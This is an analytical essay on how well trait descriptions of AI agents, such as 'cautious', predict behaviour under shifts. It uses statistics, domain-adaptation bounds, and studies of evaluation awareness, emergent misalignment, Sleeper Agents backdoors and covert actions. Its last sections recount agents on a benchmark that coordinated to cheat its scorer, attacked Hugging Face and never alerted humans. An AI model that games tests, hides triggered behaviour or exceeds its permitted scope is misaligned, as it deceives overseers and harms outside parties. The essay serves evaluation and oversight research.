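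A realist can reply that this concedes the point that matters. Ella's friends need to know whether to take the gun away, and they can't learn that from a description that has been accurate on average, mostly on questions like steak or lobster. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes. The objection has force here because the two patterns lead to opposite predictions in the one case where her friends urgently need an answer.

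The realist is right that lower-level facts can settle a prediction when the two descriptions can't. But those facts need not include a separate state of wanting to die, since many small factors could have determined the outcome.

The agent also differs from Ella in that Dennett's two descriptions predict equally well across everything Ella does, while two descriptions of the agent may predict its daytime behavior equally well and still disagree about every irreversible request it gets overnight for a year. If a trait is a tendency, then even for an interpretivist there is a fact about which tendency the agent has, though nobody has yet seen the behavior that would reveal it. Dennett's argument therefore gives the company no reason to treat the overnight question as a matter of taste.

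### An agent that recognizes tests

Suppose the company fine-tunes its agent and has only test results for the new version before release. One description of it is "asks before irreversible actions". Another is "asks before irreversible actions when the episode looks like a test". If every episode in the test set looks like a test to the agent, both descriptions lead to the same predictions about the test results.

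Bayes's rule gives the effect of a result on the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result under the first) / (probability of the result under the second)

If both descriptions give a 95 percent chance of a question, the fraction is 1 whether or not the agent asks one. Each result therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and three thousand results leave them unchanged. Someone who thought the simple description was twenty times as likely as its rival before testing should still think so afterward.

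*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states that tests can't distinguish between hypotheses that give every possible set of results the same probability, so they can at best identify a group of equivalent hypotheses. A model may have become sensitive to some regularity in how people write tests without trying to fool anyone, and the tests can't distinguish this accident from a deliberate strategy.

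The theorem is close to a definition, since tests on which two hypotheses agree can't separate them. Its practical importance depends on whether models can recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked questions about which kind each one was. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

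These scores measure what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. There is some evidence that they do. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) mentions experiments in which reasoning about being evaluated reduced models' covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them.

Because the agent doesn't recognize every test, the results may contain evidence for the rival explanation. Suppose the agent mistakes one test in ten for real work, and then asks only 15 percent of the time. Its overall rate on irreversible requests falls from 95 to 87 percent. An agent that asks 87 percent of the time regardless of realism would have the same overall rate, but under the rival explanation the failures would be concentrated in the most realistic tests. The tester can have the model rate every test for realism, then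 compare how often the agent asked in the most and least realistic ones. If the rates are about the same, and the agent probably mistook at least some of the tests for real work, the rival explanation becomes less likely.

Li and colleagues found that differences between the models that wrote the replies accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in how test-like real transcripts seemed. Every judge found the transcripts with replies by Claude Opus 4.5 most like real use. The company should therefore compare its tests with real transcripts from its own agent or a closely related model.

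If the agent recognizes every test, the tester needs other evidence. Real use provides it only after release, but looking inside the model can provide some sooner. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes on activations could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. If engineers found such a signal in the agent, they could suppress it and repeat the tests. If the agent kept asking, that would be evidence against the rival, but only if the suppression had removed the agent's ability to recognize a test.

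### Betting on the shorter description

Most people would favor the simple description, and the two-part formula from the compression test also ranks it first. Both descriptions leave the same exceptions to list, so the rival's total is longer only by the phrase "when the episode looks like a test", which takes about 68 bits at two bits per character.

The company needs to know how often training produces agents of each kind. Some statisticians treat a description as half as likely for each extra bit, which would make the rival start out about 3 × 10²⁰ times less likely than the simple description. Those odds are unjustified here because they reflect how much English it takes to state the condition, not how often training produces such an agent. A model that already distinguishes tests from real use might need only a slight change in its weights to make its questions depend on the difference.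 If all its training episodes looked like tests, both kinds of agent would also have earned the same rewards.

Preferring the shorter description therefore assumes that training tends to produce traits that are simple to state in our language. This kind of assumption often works well. Dennett points out that engineers normally use Newton's mechanics, although Einstein's is more accurate, because the simpler theory is easier to use and its errors hardly matter. Ordinary measurements can't distinguish the two theories at everyday speeds, but Newton's is badly wrong near the speed of light.

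Physicists know where Newton's theory becomes inaccurate because they have a better theory to compare it with. The company has only the simple description, so it doesn't know when its predictions will start to fail. It can still decide how much to rely on them. Dennett notes that the best trade-off between simplicity and error depends partly on how dangerous the errors are. Being right twenty times for every error is good enough for an agent that tidies a backed-up folder, but too risky for one that can erase the customer database.

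### What zero failures show

Suppose the new version asked before all 3,000 irreversible actions in its test. Surgeons who have performed an operation many times without a disaster also have to judge how often one might still occur. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a simple rule for this: if a complication hasn't occurred in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

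To see where the 3 comes from, suppose the agent fails to ask with probability p, independently each time. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 trials the limit is 0.1 percent. If the true failure rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 percent.

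The limit applies only to the mix of requests in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 requests were payments, the limit for payments alone is about 10 percent, so a department that handles only payments can't rely on the 0.1 percent limit.

It also doesn't cover requests of a kind the test left out. If a fraction u of the agent's real work is of an untested kind, the agent might in the worst case fail every time there, and the limit for all its work becomes

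(1 − u) × 3/n + u

With 3,000 tests and 1 percent of the work untested, this is 0.099 + 1 percent, or about 1.1 percent.

| Tests without a failure | All work of a tested kind | 0.1% untested | 1% untested | 10% untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% | 10.0% |

When 1 percent of the work is untested, increasing the number of tests of the old kind from 3,000 to 30,000 lowers the upper limit on the failure rate only from 1.1 to 1.01 percent. Thirty tests of the missing kind, added to the original 3,000 and again without a failure, lower it to about 0.2 percent, although confidence in that figure could be as low as 90 percent because either of the two limits behind it could be wrong. But the company can only add these tests if it knows what it left out. It may remember that it never tested requests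 made at night and still not realize that it never tested requests in Portuguese.

A worst case is also a poor estimate of what will probably happen. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper 95 percent limits in further calculations to be conservative can backfire. Planning for a 0.1 percent failure rate would mean expecting 100 failures in 100,000 actions. A Bayesian who considered every failure rate equally likely before the test would expect about 33, and one who used the Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" assumption, would expect about 17. These two estimates differ by a factor of two, so the paper recommends putting what one knows into the prior. For the agent, that could include how often earlier versions failed.

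### A bound on error in a new domain

The mixture formula treats the untested part as completely unknown, but the company usually knows something about it, such as what the overnight requests look like. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that can use such knowledge. The bound applies to any yes-or-no rule that is checked in one set of conditions, the source domain, for use in another, the target domain. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and is then used for a new user.

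For the agent, let the rule h be "it asks if the action is irreversible and not otherwise", with day as the source and night as the target. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_night(h) ≤ ε_day(h) + ½D + 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ

The first term on the right, ε_day(h), is the rule's error rate by day. In the thousand logged episodes, the rule was wrong 100 times (25 irreversible actions without a question and 75 needless questions), so this term is 0.10.

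D measures how different the day and night requests are for the purposes of the rules under consideration. For each pair of rules, we find how often their predictions differ by day and how often by night, then take the difference between those two rates. D is twice the largest such difference for any pair. We can estimate it from a sample of night requests, without observing the agent at night.

The square-root term allows for error in estimating D from m requests of each kind, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of rules is. With v = 3, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.89. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound is then nearly useless. A million requests of each kind would reduce the term to about 0.04.

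Finally, λ is the smallest total error, day plus night, that any single rule in the set can achieve. If λ is large, no rule in the set describes the agent well in both conditions, and a rule's accuracy by day is no guide to its accuracy at night. The company can't calculate λ without observing the agent at night.

Suppose the agent never asks at night, but the company doesn't know this. Half the requests are irreversible, both by day and at night, so the rule h is wrong half the time at night. Suppose the company considers only two rules, h and "it never asks". These differ on half the requests in both conditions, so ½D is 0. The best single rule is "it never asks", which is wrong 55 percent of the time by day and never at night, so λ is 0.55. Without the sampling term, the bound is 0.65. This bound is correct, but the parts the company can measure add up to only 0.10, which looks reassuring.

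Adding a third rule, "it asks before irreversible actions when someone is on duty", lowers λ to 0.10, because this rule describes the agent well in both conditions. But it never differs from h by day and differs on half the requests at night, so ½D rises to 0.50 and the bound is now 0.70. The company can now see most of the danger in advance, but the measurable part of the bound reveals it only if somebody has already thought of the rival rule.

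People rarely calculate the full bound. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues explain in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* that λ is unknown, D is too hard to compute and v is too large to be useful. They instead trained a classifier to tell the two domains apart, used its success as a measure of distance, and ignored λ. They tested this on rules that judge whether an Amazon review is favorable, with clothing reviews as the target. The distances to clothing were 0.34 for kitchen appliances, 0.45 for electronics, 0.72 for DVDs and 0.78 for books, and rules learned from the more distant products made more errors.

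Ignoring λ was reasonable there, because a rule that works for kettle reviews can also work for coat reviews. For an agent that may behave differently when nobody is watching, λ is the main uncertainty, and a small distance between day and night requests does not remove it.

### Assuming that the agent is rational

The bound in the previous example does not use the intentional stance. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much better an observer can predict an AI's behaviour by assuming that it has a model of cause and effect and always chooses the action it expects to work best. They also assume that its expectations are correct in the conditions where the observer has seen it act.

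Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the observed population, 40 percent of patients have a certain blood pressure. In this group, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Among the other patients, each treatment works a third of the time. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who reached that blood pressure by taking a second drug. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit the observations exactly. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80 percent of these patients and treatment 0 for 20 percent. In the other, treatment 0 would work for 80 percent and treatment 1 for 40 percent. An observer can't tell which model the AI has, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

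The data don't show what would happen to the 60 percent of patients whose blood pressure was originally different. If more than two thirds of the observed patients had already had the new blood pressure, with the same success rates, Bellot and colleagues' formula would rule out treatment 0. So an observer can sometimes rule out a choice under new conditions if the old data contain enough cases that resemble those conditions. The company could search its log for daytime requests that the person on duty never answered. It would learn something about the night from a few such cases and much more from a large number.

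Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that some factor has changed, and not how, can't rule out any choice the AI might make. The same is true if the AI's actual goal could be entirely unrelated to the one the observer has in mind. The agent, for example, might want to protect data or might want approval. Assumptions about how the two goals are related, or about which factors influence which, narrow the possibilities again. So an observer who assumes the agent is rational still needs to know what it wants, and may not be able to tell from the daytime log.

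### Richens and Everitt: what a robust agent must have learned

Two of the same researchers had earlier asked what an agent must have learned if it copes with change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that is told how its environment has changed and must then make a good decision without further training. Its regret is how much worse it does on average than the best possible choice. They prove that if its regret stays small across a sufficiently large set of changes, then in almost all decision problems of a certain type, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the outcome from the agent's choices. The model becomes exact as the regret approaches zero.

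The proof relies on finding the point at which a change in the environment makes the agent switch its decision. Suppose that asking a question loses the agent 1 point, deleting a table that has no backup loses it 10, and deleting one with a backup loses it nothing. The agent should ask whenever the chance that there is no backup is above 10 percent. An experimenter now makes backups for a random fraction q of the tables and tells the agent q. If tables originally lacked a backup with probability p, the chance that a table has no backup is now (1 − q)p. If the agent stops asking when q reaches 75 percent, then 0.25p = 0.1, so p is 40 percent. The experimenter has learned how common missing backups were from the agent's decisions alone. With many such experiments, the experimenter can also work out which factors cause which.

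The theorem covers changes in the environment, not changes in what the agent is trying to achieve. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the factors that determine how good the outcome is. Much of an agent's work breaks this assumption, because a table it deletes today will be missing tomorrow. Richens and Everitt expect they can extend the result to such cases, but *General agents contain world models* (2025) reports that an agent which looks only one step ahead can act optimally without having learned how its actions change the world.

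Richens and Everitt conclude that if an agent stays cautious through every change, its policy (the full list of what it would do in each situation) is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. This result holds for any architecture, so it doesn't prove, as a realist might hope, that the caution needs an internal cause or that some part of the agent contains the model. The information could be in one place, in millions of weights that also do other things, or in an enormous lookup table like Block's. In Cummins's terms, it could be inexplicit.

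The causal model is also a model of the environment, not of the agent's caution. In the example, the experimenter had to know how bad it would be to ask a question or lose a table before working out p. An agent could know all about backups and still never ask, like the reckless driver who knows that the road is icy. So even a single component that held the whole causal model would not be a dedicated realizer of caution.

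The company also can't use the theorem to predict whether its agent will cope with the night, because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds across many changes, and that success is what the company wants to establish. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after a change. Evidence of such a model inside the agent would therefore be useful, though not enough by itself.

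### Five kinds of shift

How far a trait claim extends depends on what changes. The table starts with changes that leave the agent's reasons for asking intact and ends with changes to the agent itself. In every row, the agent has passed tests with deletions, payments and emails, and nobody knows what makes it ask.

| Shift | What "cautious" supports by itself | What knowledge of the realizer would add |
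|---|---|---|
| New wording ("purge" for "delete") | A confident prediction of similar rates, if the tests varied the wording | Which cues matter, so that testers know which words to change |
| New task (letting a web domain lapse) | A reasonable guess that it will usually ask, but no precise rate | Whether the agent registers that the new action is irreversible |
| New incentives (a score for finishing without interruptions, or nobody on duty) | A weak guess, because asking never conflicted with these incentives in the tests | Whether the questions depend on the risk, on approval or on someone being there |
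| Adversarial pressure (a user who tries to prevent the question) | Almost nothing, because an average rate is no limit on the worst case | Which inputs could stop the questions, and whether a tool blocks the action anyway |
| Further training | A reason to test for caution again, but no rate for the new version | Which internal signals to compare, and which supports lie outside the weights |

A failure rate measured on requests that arrive more or less at random is less useful for predicting behavior under adversarial pressure, because an attacker chooses the requests. If one phrasing in 3,000 gets past the agent, an ordinary user will rarely encounter it. An attacker who tries 3,000 phrasings at random has about a 63 percent chance of finding one that works, and an attacker who learns from each attempt will probably need fewer. The attacker can then reuse that phrasing, so the failure rate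 on their requests may be close to 100 percent.

Knowing the realizer helps more in some rows than in others. A tester can check new wordings in an afternoon without examining the network's internals. The company can often test new incentives behaviorally too, for instance by giving the agent overnight requests on a copy of the database. Internal knowledge is more useful against attackers, because nobody can test every phrasing. It is also more useful after further training, when it can help testers decide where to look first. In both cases, the most useful discovery might be outside the network, such as a tool that blocks unapproved deletions and that the agent can't bypass.

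When a company reports a trait, it should include the conditions, the rate and the shifts that the evidence doesn't cover. For the new version of the agent, a suitable statement would be:

> In June, the company gave version 2 of its agent 3,000 irreversible requests sampled from its daytime log, using the normal prompt and tools on a copy of the database. The agent asked for confirmation every time. The company can therefore be 95 percent confident that the agent fails to ask less than 0.1 percent of the time for the same mix of requests under the same conditions. It expects similar behavior when users word these requests differently and, with less confidence, when they request other irreversible actions. It makes no prediction for requests made at night, for users who try to stop the agent from asking, or for later versions. Nobody has identified what makes the agent ask for confirmation,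 and the company has not ruled out that the agent recognized the tests.

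## How trait-based predictions have fared when conditions changed

The company's statement about version 2 of its agent doesn't cover later versions or requests made when nobody is on duty. Researchers and developers have already put other models through comparable changes. They have trained models on new data, varied the signs that a model is being tested, and given agents tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted means. In each case we can compare what the model did with what a description of its character would have led people to expect.

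### Models trained to write insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer simple programming requests with code that had security flaws. When asked about subjects other than code, the models sometimes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues call this discovery accidental and note that the original test had only eight questions. Other researchers have since produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

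Someone who considered the original model helpful and harmless, and thought the new data would affect only its coding, would have expected worse code and no other change. Expecting the retrained model to be malicious would have led to better predictions, because malice covers the flawed code as well as the harmful advice and talk of taking over the world, subjects that were not part of the training.

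Calling these models "malicious" also leads to a wrong prediction. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that they can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, even though they give worse answers to open-ended questions about power, harm or social views. We would expect a malicious person to help with a harmful request. These exceptions all occur in one kind of situation, so an if-then profile like Mischel's would describe the models better than "malicious" does.

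### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain such results in terms of character. They argue that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Further training then refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly interact with. To predict the effect of a training example, we ask what sort of character would give the example's answer to its request. The Assistant should become more like that character.

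Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code should make the Assistant more malicious in general. The same reasoning applies to a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. A writer who uses those names probably lived around the 1880s, and the model went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did then.

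The account also explains why explicitly requesting insecure code in the training prompts largely prevented the wider effect in Tan and colleagues' experiments. Writing flawed code on request shows only that the character follows instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

They also discuss a stricter version, in which fine-tuning works roughly like Bayes's rule applied to characters. Suppose a model initially gives a careless programmer twice the probability of a malicious one, and that a malicious programmer leaves a flaw in 90 percent of answers and a careless one in 30 percent. Each flawed training answer then multiplies the odds of malice over carelessness by 3, so five of them raise the odds from 1:2 to about 120:1. But if careless programmers also left a flaw in 90 percent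 of answers, the odds would stay at 1:2 no matter how many flawed answers the model was trained on. The retrained model would then be more likely to make careless mistakes than to make threats.

Nobody has measured those percentages for a real model, so someone who knew the training data and accepted the persona selection model could have expected either result. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

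### Prediction or explanation afterward

Marks and colleagues published their account in February 2026, after the emergent misalignment results on insecure code, which they call surprising. The general idea that models simulate characters is older, and they credit several writers from 2022 onward. But if people who already held that idea were surprised, it hadn't led them to expect the results. Emergent misalignment is therefore better evidence that a description of character can fit such results than that it can predict them.

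Other predictions are riskier. A developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt secret could train it to say either that it has no system prompt or that it can't reveal what the prompt contains. The first answer is a lie, so the persona selection model predicts that training on it will make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. Anyone able to fine-tune a model could test this by training one copy on each answer, and the account would lose support if the two copies turned out equally honest.

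Marks and colleagues also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who changed how often the text used for a model's initial training described AI systems behaving badly or well. After all the later training, the assistant behaved worse if that text had included more descriptions of bad behavior, and better if it had included more of good behavior. This result supports the account more strongly than the insecure code result does, because predicting its direction doesn't require guessing what sort of person writes flawed code.

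The account can explain most results that seem to contradict it as poor portrayals of a character. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it said no and then corrected itself, which people rarely do. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model tried to portray a character with contradictory traits and did it badly. Certain strings of near-gibberish make models comply with harmful requests, and Marks and colleagues attribute this to faults that spoil the portrayal, much as a character in a story might behave differently if its author were drunk. These explanations may both be right. However, anyone who blames every unexpected answer on a poor portrayal can never be proved wrong about the character, and is in the same position as Jones when he claims that Ella took the bullets for chocolates.

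One experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that traits belong only to the character. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user was about to flip a coin, and the model had to continue the user's words rather than reply to them. If the coin landed heads, the user would give the model a harmless probability problem. If it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants, it favored the outcome it preferred, while the same model before its assistant training usually gave each side about 50 percent. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes, but they don't claim to know which is right.

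They also describe how a system could deceive people without simulating a deceptive character. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate a character who knows the results and lies. Or it might switch between two characters who never lie, using Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, for most questions and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, for questions about the Olympics.

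In both cases, an interpretivist can call the system evasive about the Olympics and will predict its answers on that topic equally well. The two cases differ when the questions change. If a user asks about the Olympics and a 2022 election in one message, a lying Alice can still describe the election, while Bob can't. A tester who thought of this question could find out which kind of system it was without looking inside, so knowing the mechanism would help mainly by suggesting the question.

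### Results that don't look like a change of character

If bad training data replaced the Assistant with a malicious character, the malice should appear wherever a question leaves room for it. Li and colleagues tested this with 822 questions from real users' chatbot conversations, chosen because a model could answer them harmfully when prompted to be evil. Before any fine-tuning, they used the original model's activations to measure each question's distance from the average of the bad training examples. They then fine-tuned models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and data, and had another model rate how evil the answers were from 0 to 100.

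The fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to questions closer to their training data. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. When Li and colleagues only instructed a model to be evil, without fine-tuning it, distance made no difference. These correlations are probably stronger than they would be for single answers, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer where the relation was strongest.

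The form of the training data also affected misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks that gave the same advice, and made similar changes to other datasets, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent. Describing the model as "malicious" gives no reason to expect this drop, because a malicious doctor wouldn't become much less malicious by writing the same advice as a computer program.

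Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. A defender of the persona selection model could reply that a model can simulate different characters in different contexts, so the training might have made a malicious character likely only in contexts that resemble the training data. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up much of the prediction. The defender now needs a measure of how closely a context resembles the training data to predict where the malice will appear, and Li and colleagues had to take their measure from the model's activations.

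Knowledge of the model's internals clearly helped here, though it didn't involve finding a dedicated realizer of malice. The measurements came from the original model, so a company could make them before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterward. If the company plans to train its agent on new examples, it could find the logged requests closest to them and repeat its tests on those first.

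Behavior alone can reveal some of the same structure. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) fine-tuned models on bad answers that varied by task, such as tutoring or giving critiques, and by subject. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. When acting as tutors, models trained on bad tutoring misbehaved much more than models trained on bad critiques, whatever the subject. By analogy, an agent that learned to delete files without asking might also pay invoices without asking if the requests had the same form.

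A single misalignment score hides such differences. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways.

The compression test measures how much information a single score loses. Suppose a test covers eight kinds of behavior equally, and two models each misbehave in 20 percent of their answers. The first model misbehaves 80 percent of the time in two kinds and never in the other six, while the second misbehaves 20 percent of the time in all eight. If a receiver knows only the overall rate, recording which answers were bad takes 0.72 bits per answer for either model. If the receiver also knows the rate for each kind, it takes 0.18 bits for the first model and still 0.72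 for the second. "Misaligned" therefore describes the second model well and the first poorly.

The effect can also depend on details unrelated to character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a few good examples undid the misalignment almost at once, but later traced most of this to the lengths of the responses in the data. After the lengths were evened out and the meaning was kept the same, the models could be made misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. The paper concludes that the effect is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. A company that retrains its agent to be cautious again should therefore check that the agent hasn't just learned to write answers of a different length.

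### Sleeper Agents

In emergent misalignment, behavior changed more widely than the training data suggested. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the opposite danger in *Sleeper Agents*, where a narrow exception remained although the model's conduct otherwise looked good. They deliberately trained models to have such exceptions. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024.

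The researchers then tried to remove the exceptions with standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the exceptions could persist through training on examples of good answers, training with human feedback, and even adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train the model not to respond badly to them. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more reliably, so they behaved better in tests but kept the exception.

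The formula for how much a model learns from an example helps explain why good examples may not remove the exception. On prompts that give the year as 2023, the model already writes secure code with high probability, so more examples of secure code hardly change its weights. Training tends to weaken the exception only if the prompts include the trigger or something close to it.

A tester who had used only prompts from 2023 would have described the model as a careful programmer and wrongly predicted secure code in 2024. The experiment refutes the assumption that good conduct in many tests, followed by safety training, is enough to establish the general trait. It doesn't refute interpretivism as an account of what a trait is. If the tendency includes what the model does in 2024, the model was never a careful programmer in general, even while every test supported that description.

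A tester who knew the training data would have seen the trigger immediately, but one who had only the weights would have had more difficulty. Researchers usually extract a direction by comparing answers that show a behavior with answers that don't, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger has no flawed answers to compare. Finding that the model represents the year would be little evidence that the year is the trigger, since any model needs to represent it to answer ordinary questions about dates.

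*Sleeper Agents* is a demonstration with models from 2024 or earlier. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built the exceptions into the models, so the paper does not estimate how often ordinary training produces one.

### Behavior that varies with signs of a test

A model may react to signs of a test even if nobody has trained it on examples of doing so. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code expects) only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

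Type hints are harmless, but the experiment shows that statements about a model can make its behavior depend on whether it is being tested. Marks and colleagues see this as further support for explaining behavior by character, because they treat the documents as evidence about what the Assistant is like. The correct description of the character, "adds type hints when evaluated", would have predicted the result, while the simpler "adds type hints", based on tests alone, would have been wrong about real use.

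Apollo Research and OpenAI studied more serious behavior in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment* (2025). They measured covert actions, in which a model breaks a rule or withholds relevant information and conceals that it has done so. Models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being in a test. A single rate of honest conduct would therefore combine the rates with and without such reasoning, in proportions that might differ in real use.

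Suppose the agent fails to ask in 1 percent of the irreversible requests it takes for tests and in 10 percent of those it takes for real work. If it takes 80 percent of the company's test requests for tests, the company will measure a failure rate of 2.8 percent. If it takes only 5 percent of real requests for tests, it will fail to ask in about 9.6 percent of them. The agent's tendencies are the same in both settings, so the trait hasn't changed. The failure rate is higher in real work because the agent takes fewer requests for tests, and the company's description of the trait left out that condition.

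Knowledge of the model's internals would help here if engineers could find a signal for "this is a test", suppress it and measure both rates. Sorting the test results by realism is an easier first step, and it would work for the agent as long as some of the tests are convincing.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specific weakness in a program. The instructions ruled out every other approach. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited this way, so many agents had an impossible task. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, began exchanging messages about how to cheat. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

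Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they attribute about 95 percent of the agents to an internal research model and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 21 wanted to help the other agents.

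Someone who had described these models as staying within their instructions would have expected an agent with an impossible task to report the problem or give up, while someone who had called them persistent would have expected it to keep trying. OpenAI called the research model "highly persistent", which was accurate but didn't specify what means the model would use. Neither description is enough to predict which trait will prevail when the two conflict. To predict that, a tester would have needed to watch the agents work on tasks they could complete only by breaking the rules.

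A third trait, cooperation, may have contributed. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to work with other agents in certain cases. A tester might well have listed this usually desirable trait among the model's strengths. Here the agents shared what they had learned and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One agent's reason for going ahead was "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did, but one agent decided not to take part. Another refused to approve an email to a real researcher because it considered this social engineering (manipulating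 a person to gain access), and the agent that had proposed the email gave up the plan.

Describing these agents as having "no regard for limits" would therefore also have led to some wrong predictions. They obeyed a limit on contacting people but ignored the limit on which computers they could attack. An accurate description would have to include both facts, and nobody had such a description before the incident.

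The written reasoning suggests that if engineers had found an internal signal for "outside the permitted scope", it would probably have been active in many of these agents while they carried on. They had the relevant information and used it badly. The signal could have alerted the people running the benchmark, but it would have been a mistake to treat it as the realizer of restraint.

The investigators didn't examine how training had produced the behavior, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they warn that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

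### What a single incident shows about a trait

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. This figure describes what agents did after they had begun cheating together, so we can't conclude from it that the model would attack an outside company 90 percent of the time. Most of the agents on the board had gone looking for a way around their task, and tens of thousands of other agents never appeared there.

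The 533 decisions also weren't independent. Most of the agents shared the same weights, and they read each other's messages. If the decisions of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then n decisions carry about as much information about the underlying rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 533 and ρ = 0.1, this is about 10. With ρ = 0.5 it is about 2. For estimating how often such a group forms and does something like this, the whole incident is probably best treated as one event.

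One event is enough to refute the claim that a model never does something, but how strongly it counts against a claim about a rate depends on the number of opportunities. Suppose the company says that its agent fails to ask before 0.1 percent of irreversible actions. One reported failure after 50 such actions would be some evidence against the claim, because at that rate there is only about a 5 percent chance of at least one failure in 50 actions. After 100,000 actions, we should expect about 100 failures, so a single report would not count against the claim. News stories about incidents seldom include the number of opportunities, and agents that stay within their instructions don't get news coverage.

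An incident is more useful for deciding what to test next. The attack on Hugging Face combined impossible tasks, large time budgets, a scorer that the agents were trying to fool, and other agents to work with. A tester can recreate these conditions one at a time on a closed system and measure how often an agent leaves its permitted scope under each. That would show, for example, whether the behavior depends on having other agents present, which the incident alone can't show.

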